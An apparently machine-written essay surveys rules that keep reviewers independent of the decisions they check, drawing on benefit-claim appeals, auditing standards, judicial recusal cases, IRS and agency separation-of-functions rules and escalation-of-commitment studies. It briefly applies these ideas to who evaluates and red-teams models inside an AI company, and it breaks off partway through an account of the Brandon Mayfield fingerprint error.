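# Rules that reviewers be independent of the decision they review, and their use in AI evaluation and red-teaming

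## What it means for a reviewer to be independent of a decision

Many institutions have one person check a decision that another has made. An appeal court reviews a judgment, an auditor examines a company's accounts, and an insurer reconsiders a claim it has refused. Rules on reviewer independence bar people from this role if they have certain ties to the decision or to those who made it, on the theory that such ties bias a reviewer's judgement, or at least make the result hard for others to trust.

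One example is the US rule on denied employee benefits, which covers the health and disability plans that private employers and unions run for workers under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. When a plan refuses a claim, the worker can appeal inside the plan. *Claims procedure*, in the July 2026 version of the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), bars the person who denied the claim and that person's subordinates from hearing the appeal. If the denial depended on a medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a health professional who was not consulted on the denial and is not a subordinate of anyone who was. The reviewer must also give no deference to the original denial.

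Suppose a claims examiner refuses to pay for a back operation after asking an orthopaedic surgeon whether the patient needs it. Neither the examiner nor her assistant can decide the appeal, but her manager can. The Department of Labor's *Group Health and Disability Plans Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation*, an official FAQ, confirms that a direct supervisor may review the decision, because the regulation excludes only the original decision-maker and her subordinates. On that reading, a colleague of the same rank could also decide the appeal, even if he is a close friend of hers. The surgeon cannot serve as the required medical adviser on the appeal. If the patient asks who the surgeon was, the plan must give the surgeon's name, not just the name of a consulting firm. If the plan has a second round of appeal, the same exclusions apply to the person who decided the first round and that person's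 subordinates.

The Labor Department intended this kind of independence to be limited. Its draft had required the medical adviser to be "independent", and some commenters asked what that meant. The Department answered in the Federal Register (2000) that the adviser must be neither someone consulted the first time nor a subordinate of such a person. Other commenters objected to the cost of a second decision-maker in a small business, where one person, often the owner, runs the whole plan. The Department kept the requirement but applied it only to health and disability plans. A worker appealing a pension decision has a right to a "full and fair review", but this provision does not guarantee a different reviewer.

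### Four tests

Two terms help in comparing rules like this one. The maker of a decision is anyone who took the decision under review or whose work it approves. A reviewer is a person or body with the job of judging whether a decision is sound, either after somebody has taken it or just before it takes effect. Most independence rules then apply some mixture of four tests:

- The participation test bars a reviewer who took part in the decision.
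- The consultation test bars a reviewer whom the makers consulted on the decision, or limits the reviewer's contact with them.
- The acquaintance test bars a reviewer who has a personal or professional relationship with the people involved.
- The subordination test bars a reviewer whom the makers can direct, pay, promote or dismiss.

The benefits regulation applies narrow versions of the participation and subordination tests to the person who decides the appeal, but it applies the consultation test only to the medical adviser. A plan official who informally advised the examiner but did not make the denial seems free to decide the appeal. These provisions also do not bar a reviewer from calling the examiner to ask about her reasoning.

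The required appeals have no test for whom the reviewer knows. Some plans also offer voluntary rounds of appeal. If a claimant asks about one of these, the plan must disclose anything that may affect the decision-maker's impartiality, including a past or present relationship with a party, but the claimant decides whether to go ahead.

The subordination test in the regulation is also narrow. It covers only the chain of command between two individuals, who may both work for an insurer that saves money whenever a denial stands. The Labor Department cited this conflict of interest in the Federal Register (2016) when it tightened the rules for disability claims. Under the current regulation, the reviewer may still work for the insurer, but a disability plan may not base hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely an adjudicator or expert is to support denials.

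### Independence, objectivity and competence

All four tests concern who made what, who advised whom, and who reports to whom. An outsider could check most of these ties with an organisation chart and a list of meetings. Objectivity can't be checked this way because it is a state of mind, the readiness to follow the evidence to an unwelcome answer. Competence is the ability to do the work.

The benefits regulation has separate requirements for competence and independence. The medical adviser on an appeal must have appropriate training and experience in the relevant field of medicine. Another clause requires the adviser to be someone other than the person the plan consulted earlier. These requirements can conflict, because the best-qualified specialist in a rare disease may be the one who advised on the denial. Excluding that specialist allows for a fresh opinion but loses their knowledge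 of the case.

Independence also differs from objectivity. Glazer and Jaenicke helped to draft a conceptual framework for the Independence Standards Board, a private US body that wrote independence standards for the auditors of public companies between 1997 and 2001, and they reprint it in *A Pathology of the Independence Standards Board's Conceptual Framework Project*. Under that framework, an auditor who breaks an independence rule may still be objective, but is not independent. The rules apply to everyone because the ties they cover bias auditors in general, even if some individuals are immune. An auditor can also keep every rule and still not be independent. The framework's example is an auditor whose close friend is the chief financial officer of the company under audit. Even if no rule forbids the friendship, the auditor is not independent if it compromises his objectivity, or if well-informed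 investors could reasonably conclude that the risk of this is too high.

Professions do not use "independence" and "objectivity" consistently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, publishes the standards for auditing government programmes, known as the Yellow Book. The Yellow Book's *Ethical Principles* makes independence one component of objectivity, along with impartiality, intellectual honesty and freedom from conflicts of interest. Readers therefore have to check whether each rulebook uses "independent" to describe a person's ties or their frame of mind.

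### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish two kinds of independence. Independence in fact, or "independence of mind", means that no improper influence is affecting the auditor's judgement. GAO's *Independence* defines independence in appearance as the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that an auditor's integrity, objectivity or professional scepticism had been compromised.

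The third party is imaginary. GAO assumes that this person has the skill and experience to assess the auditor's judgement, and weighs all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know, including any precautions already in place. An uninformed person's suspicion therefore does not count. The auditor also does not have to be independent of everybody. If a legislature orders an audit of an executive agency's programme, GAO requires the auditor to be independent of the agency, but not of the legislature.

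One of the two main disputes in the Independence Standards Board's project was whether auditors should have to appear independent as well as be independent. The largest audit firms were wary of including appearance. KPMG argued that appearances alone cannot change the quality of an audit or the reliability of a set of accounts. In a paper, the accountants' professional body added that the regulator's ideas about what looks bad were subjective and lacked an empirical basis. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, held that investors stay confident only as long as auditors both are and seem independent. Glazer and Jaenicke suspect that the firms also had a practical motive, since an appearance standard would let a regulator forbid profitable services without proof that they had ever corrupted an audit. Most of the project's task force wanted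 to include appearance, and the final draft covered both actual and apparent independence.

KPMG's point holds for a single audit, because no number in the accounts changes when a reader learns that the auditor and the finance chief are friends. But the point is not much use to readers. The framework concedes that investors cannot directly assess independence of mind, and if so, they must rely mostly on visible ties. The framework does address the firms' worry in one respect. It warns against measures that make accounts more credible but less reliable, a result it calls self-defeating.

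### The threats in the Yellow Book

The benefits regulation names the people it excludes. The Yellow Book mostly works another way: auditors look for "threats" to their independence, judge how serious these are one by one and together, and apply safeguards until the remaining threat is acceptable to the informed third party. A safeguard might be to take one auditor off the team, or to have an auditor from outside the team go over the work. GAO lists seven categories of threat:

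- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the auditor, who may for instance be negotiating for a job with the audited body.
- Self-review: an auditor who has supplied other services fails to judge that earlier work properly, for example when reporting on an accounting system that the audit organisation designed.
- Bias: political, ideological, social or other convictions lead the auditor away from an objective position.
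- Familiarity: a close or long relationship has the same effect. GAO's examples include a family member in senior management and a long association between senior auditors and the audited body.
- Undue influence: people outside the audit organisation put pressure on it, perhaps by threatening to replace the auditor over the content of a report.
- Management participation: the auditor acts as a manager of the audited body, say by voting on its board or drafting its plan to correct the faults that the audit found.
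- Structural: the audit unit sits in the wrong place within government, such as inside the reporting line of the department it audits.

These categories overlap with the four tests but don't match them one to one. The participation test covers self-review and management participation, the acquaintance test covers familiarity, and the subordination test covers structural threats and much of undue influence. Consultation has no separate category. Self-review is the nearest fit, because an adviser whose opinion shaped a decision has a stake in it, although GAO describes that threat in terms of services an auditor has provided. None of the four tests would rule out a reviewer who owns shares in the company or has detested the programme for years. Rules usually deal with financial interests and strongly held views separately.

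This list appears to use the wording of the 2018 edition. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) has since replaced that edition for financial audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2025 and for performance audits beginning on or after that date. GAO's summary, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), highlights changes to the management of audit quality and guidance for financial audits, so the new edition probably keeps the seven threats.

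The other major dispute in the Independence Standards Board's project was over the threats approach. The SEC preferred uniform prohibitions and rejected the approach in 2000 because it relied on firms to analyse themselves. The Board's executive director replied that the SEC had misread the proposal, which was a method for standard-setters, not individual firms, to decide what to prohibit. That reply would be weaker for the Yellow Book, which tells auditors to assess threats to their own independence, though it also lists some services that always destroy independence. A flat exclusion like the one in the benefits regulation is crude, but anyone can check whether a plan has followed it.

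### No one should be judge in their own cause

The idea is much older than auditing. A Roman imperial law of 376, preserved in the Code of Justinian, set out the rule that no one ought to be his own judge. In England the best-known statement is Sir Edward Coke's, in Dr Bonham's Case of 1610. The College of Physicians in London had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence. Its own censors had summoned and sentenced him, and half of any fine went to the College. Coke, then Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, held that the censors could not be judges, officers and parties in the same matter, and cited the Latin maxim that no one should be judge in his own cause. Modern rules extend "cause" well beyond financial interests such as the College's, to cover someone like the claims examiner, who may gain nothing if the appeal fails and has only an earlier opinion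 to defend.

### Makers and reviewers in an AI company

In a company that develops AI models, research and engineering teams train the model. They choose the data, run the long computation that gives the model its general abilities, and then adjust its behaviour and add safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests. Other staff evaluate the model by running structured tests of what it can do (help with a cyberattack, for instance) and how it behaves. Red-teamers try to make the model or its safeguards fail, to find the weak points before somebody else does. Senior managers or a committee compare the results with the safety framework, which is the published policy on which risks the company tests for and what the company does when a model crosses a threshold. They then decide whether to release the model, hold it back or add protections. Companies divide these jobs differently, and at some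 of them the same people do several.

Several of these steps can be the decision under review, and a person's role depends on which one it is. An engineer who attacks a filter that her colleagues built is reviewing their judgement that the filter works. If she concludes that it does, and the committee relies on her conclusion to approve the launch, she becomes an adviser on the launch. She then fails the consultation test for a later review of whether the launch was justified, and the participation test for a review of how well the red-teaming was done. Evaluation also tends to come before release, so the evaluator is usually judging a decision that is about to take effect, while colleagues wait for the answer. When a training team runs an evaluation to decide what to train next, the evaluation is part of building the model rather than a review, and whoever runs it is a maker.

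## Reviewers who took part in the decision

The participation test guards mainly against the self-review threat. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) attribute this threat to a lack of critical perspective on one's own work.

The test is harder to apply when the reviewer only signed one form, did the work ten years ago, or shares an office with the person who did it. Any version of the test therefore has to specify how large a part counts, how recent it must be, and whether a colleague's part counts as the reviewer's own.

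### How large a part counts

US federal judges who took almost any part in a ruling are disqualified from hearing the appeal. Section 47 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Disqualification of trial judge to hear appeal* (2019), bars judges from hearing an appeal from the decision of a case or issue they tried. The rule is needed because trial judges can be promoted to the appeal courts or sit there temporarily. In *Moran v. Dillingham* (1899), the U.S. Supreme Court read an earlier version of the rule, from an 1891 statute, strictly. It held that a judge who had heard a case on its merits could not sit on an appeal over any question in it that involved "in any degree" a matter he had ruled on.

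Nuclear engineers have a narrower rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* sets quality-assurance criteria for US nuclear power plants, and Criterion III requires a check that each design is adequate. The checkers can review the design, redo the calculations by another method, or run tests, but they must be people "other than those who performed the original design". Read literally, this allows a manager to check a design they approved but did not draw. A parallel nuclear rule on FindLaw excludes those "responsible for" the original design, which seems to exclude the manager too.

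Rules for auditors are also based on responsibility and influence. The IIA tells internal auditors not to assess specific activities for which they were previously responsible. One of GAO's examples of a self-review threat is an auditor who recently held a position at the audited body with significant influence over the subject of the audit. A former finance director would fit that description, but a former clerk in the same department probably wouldn't.

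The threshold can be close to zero for someone who argued one side of the case. Mitchell Hamline's *Combination of Investigatory and Adjudicative Functions* (2015), a chapter on Minnesota administrative law, reports that the state's court of appeals cautioned about any participation, "no matter how minimal", in an agency's decision-making by a lawyer who has acted as the agency's advocate.

### How long ago

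Section 47 has no time limit. A judge who tried a case twenty years ago still can't hear the appeal.

The IIA presumes that an internal auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance (an independent assessment for others to rely on) on an activity she was responsible for within the previous 12 months. The sentence before this rule bars auditors from assessing activities they used to be responsible for, with no time limit. The 12-month rule therefore doesn't by itself permit auditors to audit their old departments after a year, though people sometimes read it that way. If an auditor ran payroll until 14 months ago, the presumption doesn't apply, but the audit function still has to consider whether she would be judging procedures she set up.

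The IIA is more lenient about advice. If the audit function once advised on an activity and now has to audit it, there is no fixed waiting period, but the chief audit executive must confirm that the advice doesn't impair objectivity and choose staff accordingly. An auditor who wants to advise on an activity she used to run only has to disclose the conflict to whoever asked for the advice.

A fixed wait of this kind is called a cooling-off period. In external auditing, it applies to the engagement quality reviewer, an experienced auditor who checks the team's main judgements before the firm issues its report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates audits of US public companies, and its Auditing Standard 1220 bars anyone who was the engagement partner, or partner in charge, on either of the two preceding audits from serving as the reviewer. It exempts the smallest firms, which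 may have no one else. The international standard, ISQM 2, also sets a two-year wait.

GAO's *Engagement Quality Reviews* requires only that the reviewer not belong to the current audit team, and relies on safeguards to deal with earlier involvement. GAO explains that when auditors return to the same body every year, the difficult matters often stay the same, and judgements from earlier audits continue to influence later ones. Suppose a partner accepted a bank's method for valuing its loans and the team has used it ever since. If she becomes the quality reviewer three years later, she has met the two-year wait but is still reviewing her own judgement. GAO's reasoning implies that the wait should last as long as the old judgement remains in use. A fixed number of years only approximates this, but it can be checked.

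Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, covers people who move in the opposite direction, from auditor to client. An audit firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part "in any capacity" in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. The former auditor is now responsible for the accounts that his old colleagues would check. Those colleagues may not have helped prepare the accounts, so the concern is partly that they would trust him too readily.

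### Whether a colleague's part counts

Section 206 disqualifies the whole firm because of one person's move. GAO similarly treats all the offices and units of an audit organisation as one when it assesses independence. If a firm's Denver office designed an agency's accounting system, the firm's Boston office has a self-review threat when it audits that system, even if nobody in Boston has spoken to the designers.

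Criterion III, by contrast, allows the people who check a nuclear design to come "from the same organization" as the designers. (The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, proposed in 2026 to let licensees choose a newer, internationally aligned quality-assurance standard, so this may not remain the only rule.) The IIA's rules also apply mainly to individuals, with one exception: if the chief audit executive is responsible for a function, someone outside internal audit must oversee the audit of it.

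The purposes of the checks probably explain much of this difference. A design check is mainly meant to catch errors, which a competent engineer from the same organization can do. An audit report also has to persuade outsiders, who can't tell how well a firm keeps its offices apart.

### Williams v. Pennsylvania

The best-known modern case on participation concerned a judge who had once been a prosecutor. In 1986 a Philadelphia jury convicted Terrance Williams of murder and sentenced him to death. The district attorney, Ronald Castille, had approved the trial prosecutor's request to seek the death penalty. Castille later joined the Pennsylvania Supreme Court and became its chief justice.

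Williams filed a new petition in 2012, arguing that the prosecutor had obtained false testimony from his codefendant and suppressed evidence in his favour (Justia, *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, 2016). A lower court found that the prosecutor had unlawfully withheld evidence and stayed the execution. The state then asked Castille's court to lift the stay. Williams asked Castille to withdraw from the case, or at least to let the full court decide whether he should. Castille refused without explanation, joined the opinion that reinstated the death sentence, and retired two weeks later.

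The US Supreme Court ruled for Williams by five votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Williams v. Pennsylvania*. It held that the constitutional guarantee of due process forbids a judge to sit if he earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" in the defendant's case. UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* says the Court counted Castille's authorisation of the death penalty request as such involvement. The Court rejected Pennsylvania's argument, described in the George Washington Law Review, that his approval was merely "ministerial", meaning a formality.

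The standard is objective. The Court asked whether the average judge in Castille's position would be likely to be neutral. In SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, the law professor Richard Re stresses that the Court did not accuse Castille of actual bias. It doubted that such a judge would be neutral because a former prosecutor may be "psychologically wedded" to his old position, want to seem consistent, or give more weight to what he remembers of the case than to what the parties argue. The misconduct claim was also, in part, a criticism of the office Castille had run. The Court did not think the passage of almost thirty years made a difference.

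But the rule does not cover decisions made by a judge's former colleagues. A former district attorney may still hear cases his office prosecuted if he had no significant personal part in them. Re finds this hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning, because a judge who wants to defend his old office's reputation will want to do so in those cases too.

Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, argued that Castille had decided only whether to seek the death penalty. Roberts said Castille had never considered whether the trial prosecutor hid evidence, so he could not have prejudged that question. Justice Clarence Thomas added that the later petition was a separate proceeding from the criminal case. He pointed out that a broad rule would have disqualified John Marshall from *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case that established the courts' power to strike down laws. Marshall had sealed the commission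 that Marbury was suing to obtain and had failed to deliver it.

The disagreement is over which decision was under review. If it was the handling of the evidence, Roberts is right that Castille did not make it, and the objection to him is mostly that he had supervised the person who did. But Castille did make one of the most important choices in the prosecution, which matters if the prosecution as a whole was under review. The majority avoided this question by applying its rule to the whole case. That seems better when the sentence is death, because a finding that the prosecutor cheated would also discredit the sentence Castille had authorised.

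### Why an agency may investigate and then judge

US law is much more tolerant of officials who investigate a matter and then rule on it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board held a closed hearing to investigate Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, then announced a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence temporarily. The charges were that he had practised under another name, split fees and let an unlicensed doctor operate. A lower federal court stopped the second hearing, holding that the board could not fairly judge charges it had investigated.

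The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It presumes that officials who decide cases are honest, and a challenger must show, on "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness", that the risk of bias is too high. The board's two tasks also differed. An investigation determines whether there is enough evidence to bring a charge, and a hearing determines whether the charge is true once the accused has answered it. A judge who signs an arrest warrant may preside at the trial for the same reason, and an acquittal does not mean that the warrant was a mistake.

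A footnote in *Withrow* distinguishes the case from review in the strict sense. The Court had held in earlier cases on parole and probation revocation that when the law requires review of an initial decision, someone other than the original decision-maker must carry it out. The Wisconsin board never had to review its own decisions, so the case is less of an exception to the participation test than it first appears.

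Two older cases that the Court relied on come closer to a true exception. In 1948 it let members of the Federal Trade Commission hear a case about the cement industry's pricing system, although some of them had already said publicly that the system was illegal. The companies could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, so the Court did not assume that the commissioners' minds were closed. It also observed that if the Commission stepped aside, no other body could hear the complaint. In 1947 the Court allowed a hearing examiner to continue with a case after higher courts had found that he wrongly excluded evidence. An official in his position faces the same question again, but with instructions from a higher court on what he got wrong.

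In *In re Murchison* (1955), a Michigan judge questioned witnesses in secret as a "one-man grand jury", charged two of them with contempt, and then tried and convicted them himself. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions, partly because he had probably relied on his own impressions from the secret session, which no one could cross-examine. Congress bars federal agency staff who investigate or prosecute a case from advising on its outcome, but it exempts the heads of the agency.

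The *Withrow* opinion defends the overlap partly on practical grounds, quoting an earlier warning that a ban "would bring down too many procedures". That concern is real for small boards, but the Wisconsin board found a simple way to address it. After the lower court ruled against the board, it began assigning each new case to one member for investigation and kept the other members out of that work.

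*Withrow* and *Williams* are hard to reconcile when an agency head votes to bring charges and later votes on guilt. In *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Andrew Vollmer, a law professor and former deputy general counsel of the SEC, argues that *Williams* should prevail for individuals, so a commissioner who approved the charges would have to step aside. The agency could still both bring and decide cases, because commissioners change over time and its quorum rules would let the remaining ones decide nearly every case. Vollmer's proposal is not settled law, but it shows that individuals can be barred from doing both without splitting up the agency.

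### Why prisoners' motions go back to the sentencing judge

Federal prisoners can challenge a conviction or sentence by a motion under section 2255 of Title 28, for example because their lawyer was incompetent. Under the procedural rules, the motion goes to the judge who conducted the trial and imposed the sentence. Section 47 does not prevent this, since the motion is not an appeal.

The usual reason for letting trial judges review challenges to their own cases is that they know what happened. In *Carvell v. United States* (1949), a federal appeals court called the practice highly desirable because a judge who remembers the trial is less likely to believe false claims about it. This makes less sense when a prisoner says the judge misled him about the consequences of pleading guilty than when he says his lawyer slept through the testimony, because the judge's own memory is then in dispute.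 The Supreme Court warned in *Murchison* against judges relying on private knowledge that no one can test.

A judge's familiarity with a trial has not always been enough to justify having that judge review it, either. In *Clemmons v. Wolfe* (2004), a man convicted in a state court challenged his conviction in federal court, where the case went to his original trial judge, who had since become a federal judge. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, called the idea behind section 47 a "bedrock principle" but found that the statute's wording did not cover the case. It still held that judges in this position must withdraw, because people could reasonably question their impartiality. This judge knew the trial as well as any judge who receives a section 2255 motion, but the proceeding had a different purpose. It gives state prisoners a check by a separate court system, while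 a section 2255 motion gives the original court a chance to correct itself, after which the prisoner can seek permission to appeal to other judges.

### Evidence that people favour their own decisions

Much of the research on self-review concerns "escalation of commitment", the tendency to invest more in a failing choice because one made it oneself. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play the financial officer of a company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million in research funds. The other half learned that a previous officer had made the choice. All of them then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

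Students who had made a choice that turned out badly gave the same division $13.1 million on average, compared with $9.4 million from those who had inherited a bad choice. When the division had done well, the difference was much smaller, $9.2 million against $8.4 million. Responsibility for the earlier choice therefore had a larger effect after bad results, when a reviewer's honesty is also most important.

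Later results are mixed. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) found little evidence of the same pattern in marketing decisions across seven comparisons with 365 participants. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of the wider literature, found that people do escalate more when they were responsible for the first decision. The effect is probably real but seems to depend on the setting.

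These experiments measure spending, but a reviewer gives a verdict. David Schoorman's *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (1988) examines a closer equivalent, supervisors' performance ratings of 354 clerical employees in a large public organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in the decision to hire or promote an employee and agreed with it gave higher ratings than supervisors who had played no part. Those who had taken part but been overruled gave lower ratings than the uninvolved supervisors. Participation can therefore bias a reviewer against a decision as well as in its favour, and a rule that excludes only the decision's supporters would still let its opponents review it.

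Schoorman did not assign supervisors to employees at random, so the supervisors who agreed may have chosen well, and those who objected may have spotted real weaknesses. An earlier laboratory experiment by Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) makes it less likely that this is the full explanation. Participants who had decided to promote an employee later judged his performance more favourably than people who saw the same record but had not made the decision.

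None of these studies tested auditors or appeal judges, who are trained and have professional reputations to protect. The studies support keeping people from reviewing their own decisions, but they offer little guidance on how long a cooling-off period should be, since the five years in Staw's experiment were simulated in a single sitting.

### A reviewer who wrote the criteria

Suppose a hospital asks a surgeon to write the criteria for joining its transplant list, and a committee that doesn't include her uses them to turn a patient down. Can she hear his appeal?

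She did not make the decision, and the cement case suggests that holding a general view in advance does not disqualify a reviewer. The Court said there that a judge may hear a case after giving an opinion on whether certain types of conduct are illegal. But other fields count the criteria as part of the work. GAO lists the choice of suitable criteria among the significant judgements that a quality reviewer must evaluate. Under ASME NQA-1, the American nuclear industry's quality standard, a supervisor who set the inputs for a subordinate's design or ruled out alternatives may check it only if no one else competent is available.

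The answer should depend on what the patient disputes. If he says that the committee misread his test results, the surgeon has no earlier judgement of her own to defend, and she may understand the criteria better than anyone. But she would be reviewing her own work if he says that the age limit is arbitrary, or if the limit forced the committee to refuse him, even if he never mentions it.

An appeal can change from one kind of complaint to the other. A patient who learns that the committee read his results correctly may well go on to challenge the limit itself. It is safer for someone other than the surgeon to decide the appeal from the start, and for the surgeon to explain her criteria in writing so that the patient can read and answer them.

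## Reviewers who were consulted on the decision or talk to its makers

The surgeon in the benefits example fails the consultation test for having advised the claims examiner before the denial. A different problem arises if the plan finds a new medical adviser who has never heard of the case, but who then phones the examiner during the appeal to ask what she thinks of the patient.

People use "consultation" to mean both advising on the original decision and talking to its makers as a reviewer, but the two need different rules. One rule bars anyone who advised on the decision from reviewing it. The other lets a person serve as reviewer but restricts what the makers may tell them during the review. A rulebook can have either rule without the other, and the benefits regulation only excludes earlier advisers.

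### Excluding the earlier adviser

An adviser, like the decision's maker, has an opinion on record to defend, though the maker may have ignored the adviser's. The benefits regulation excludes even advisers whose advice was ignored, so a surgeon who recommended paying for the operation can't advise on the appeal. The patient loses a sympathetic expert, but an overruled adviser may be biased against the decision, as the overruled supervisors in Schoorman's study seemed to be.

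Some rules exclude everyone who worked on an earlier advisory stage. US agencies must consult federal wildlife officials about projects that could harm an endangered species, and can apply for an exemption if the consultation goes against them. The Endangered Species Committee's *Separation of functions and ex parte communications* (2016) bars agency employees who took part in that consultation from advising the Secretary who considers the application. The administrative law judge and technical staff on the case also may not work under anyone who took part.

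Informal advice is harder to classify. Suppose the claims examiner asks a surgeon over lunch whether people with slipped discs usually need an operation, and the surgeon answers. The surgeon has given only a general view, much like the trade commissioners in the cement case. If the examiner also describes this patient's scans, the surgeon has probably formed an opinion about the case itself and should not advise on the appeal. But nobody writes down a lunch conversation, so the patient can't object to it.

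### How the US tax agency limits contact

When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a tax return and proposes more tax, the taxpayer can take the dispute to Appeals, an IRS office that tries to settle such cases without litigation. Some proposals in Congress would have moved this work outside the agency. In the Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998, Congress instead kept it inside and tried to make it more independent. Section 1001(a)(4) required the IRS to prohibit "ex parte" (one-sided) communications between appeals officers and other IRS employees, to the extent that they appear to compromise the officers' independence. A conversation can therefore fall under the prohibition even if it did not change the result.

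The IRS's *Ex Parte Communications Between Appeals and Other Internal Revenue Service Employees* (Revenue Procedure 2012-18, 2012) contains the current rules. Suppose an examiner rejects a restaurant owner's travel expenses and he appeals. The examiner sends Appeals the case file, which contains her proposed decision and his written protest. The file does not count as a one-sided communication. Her cover note should not argue for an outcome. If it does, she must send the owner a copy, as she must with any written rebuttal of his protest.

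She also may not add comments to the file to influence Appeals. But if she wrote during the audit that the owner seemed evasive, and this was relevant to her work at the time, the comment can stay in the file. She could not say the same thing to the appeals officer over the phone.

Once Appeals has the case, the two offices can discuss procedural matters privately. They can discuss the substance only if the owner has a chance to take part:

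| Appeals may discuss with the examiner alone | Appeals must give the taxpayer a chance to take part |
|---|---|
| Whether she asked for a record and received it | Whether the taxpayer's facts are accurate, and how much they matter |
| What an illegible note says | Whether the taxpayer seemed credible or cooperative |
| Purely mathematical tax calculations | How to interpret a legal authority that either side cites |
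| When the case will probably close | The strengths of each side's position, or the result she wants |

Giving the owner a chance to take part in a meeting or call means inviting him and making a reasonable effort to find a date. For a written message, it means sending him a copy and giving him an opportunity to reply. He can waive this right for one conversation or for the whole case. If he keeps delaying, Appeals can hold the meeting without him.

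The rules still let Appeals draw on what the examiner knows. If the owner produces significant new evidence, such as receipts he never showed her, Appeals should generally let her comment on it and must tell him the results. After the case closes, Appeals can explain the settlement to the examiners without inviting the owner, since the decision has already been made. Appeals officers may also attend general discussions of tax issues with other staff. They may take legal advice from the agency's lawyers within limits, but usually don't have to follow it.

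These rules are easy to break by accident. An appeals officer might call the examiner to ask what a smudged note says, and the examiner might reply that it says "no receipts" and add that the owner lied throughout. The officer may ask that question, but the examiner's remark about lying breaks the rules. The officer can usually remedy the breach by promptly telling the owner what the examiner said and giving him time to respond. If he wants a further remedy, such as a different appeals officer, Appeals must ask for his views, but an Appeals manager decides. The IRS also states that the rules create no substantive rights affecting how much tax he owes.

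*Expanding Ex Parte*, a post on the tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing, grants that the rule's goal has some merit but argues that the rule can get in the way when Appeals needs legal advice and can duplicate work in an understaffed agency. The post also argues that the rule means almost nothing to low-income taxpayers, because the IRS processes their cases in batches and no single examiner knows enough about any one case to influence an appeals officer. This last objection seems right, and it shows that the rule is meant to protect people whose cases have an examiner with an opinion.

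### Separation of functions in federal agencies

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 covers formal hearings in US federal agencies. When the Federal Trade Commission accuses a company of deceptive selling, for example, its staff investigate and prosecute, an administrative law judge hears the evidence, and the commissioners can review the judge's decision. All of these people work for the same agency. Section 554(d) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code separates them with three rules:

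- The judge may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part.
- The judge may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency.
- Employees who investigated or prosecuted the case, or a factually related one, may not take part or advise in the decision or in the agency's review of it. They may appear only as witnesses or counsel in the public proceedings.

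The first rule limits contact, and the third excludes people because of their earlier work. The tax rule has no such exclusion. An IRS examiner can say almost anything to Appeals if the taxpayer is on the call, whereas a trade commission prosecutor can argue her case at the hearing but can't help the judge decide it afterwards.

Agencies use the term "ex parte" differently. *Separation of Functions* (1984), an article in the Energy Law Journal, explains that the "ex parte" rules for agency hearings concern contacts with interested people outside the agency, while "separation of functions" deals with the agency's own staff. The IRS, however, uses "ex parte" for conversations between its own employees.

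Section 554(d) has exceptions for initial licence applications, some utility and transport cases, and the heads of the agency. A commissioner can therefore approve an investigation and later vote on the result, an overlap Vollmer wants to end.

In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), a federal appeals court had to decide how far the third rule extends. The administrative law judge had been a legal adviser to one of the commissioners while the Commission was investigating Grolier. His job then was neither to investigate nor to prosecute, but the court held that the rule could still cover him if he had received one-sided information about the case or had developed a "will to win" through earlier involvement. It sent the case back for the Commission to establish what he had done.

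Some agencies exclude more people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Separation of functions*, which governs certain hearings at the US housing department, also excludes anyone who tried to conciliate the dispute. Conciliators may have heard offers and admissions that the parties would not repeat in front of a judge.

### The Brandon Mayfield fingerprint error

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify them. An FBI computer search for one of the prints produced 20 candidates. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, compared the candidates with the print and concluded that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner, John Massey, verified the match, and their unit chief, Michael Wieners, agreed.

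In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident" without first finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI then withdrew its identification and apologised.

The main account of what went wrong is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Massey knew from the start that Green had declared a match. He was otherwise fairly independent, since he was a retired examiner on contract and did not rely on Green for assignments or promotion. Colleagues said he would not have let Green's opinion sway him, but he declined an interview and had left no notes on his reasoning. Wieners knew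 what both men had concluded and told investigators that his high regard for them had biased his review. He had not done a full examination, and no policy required one.

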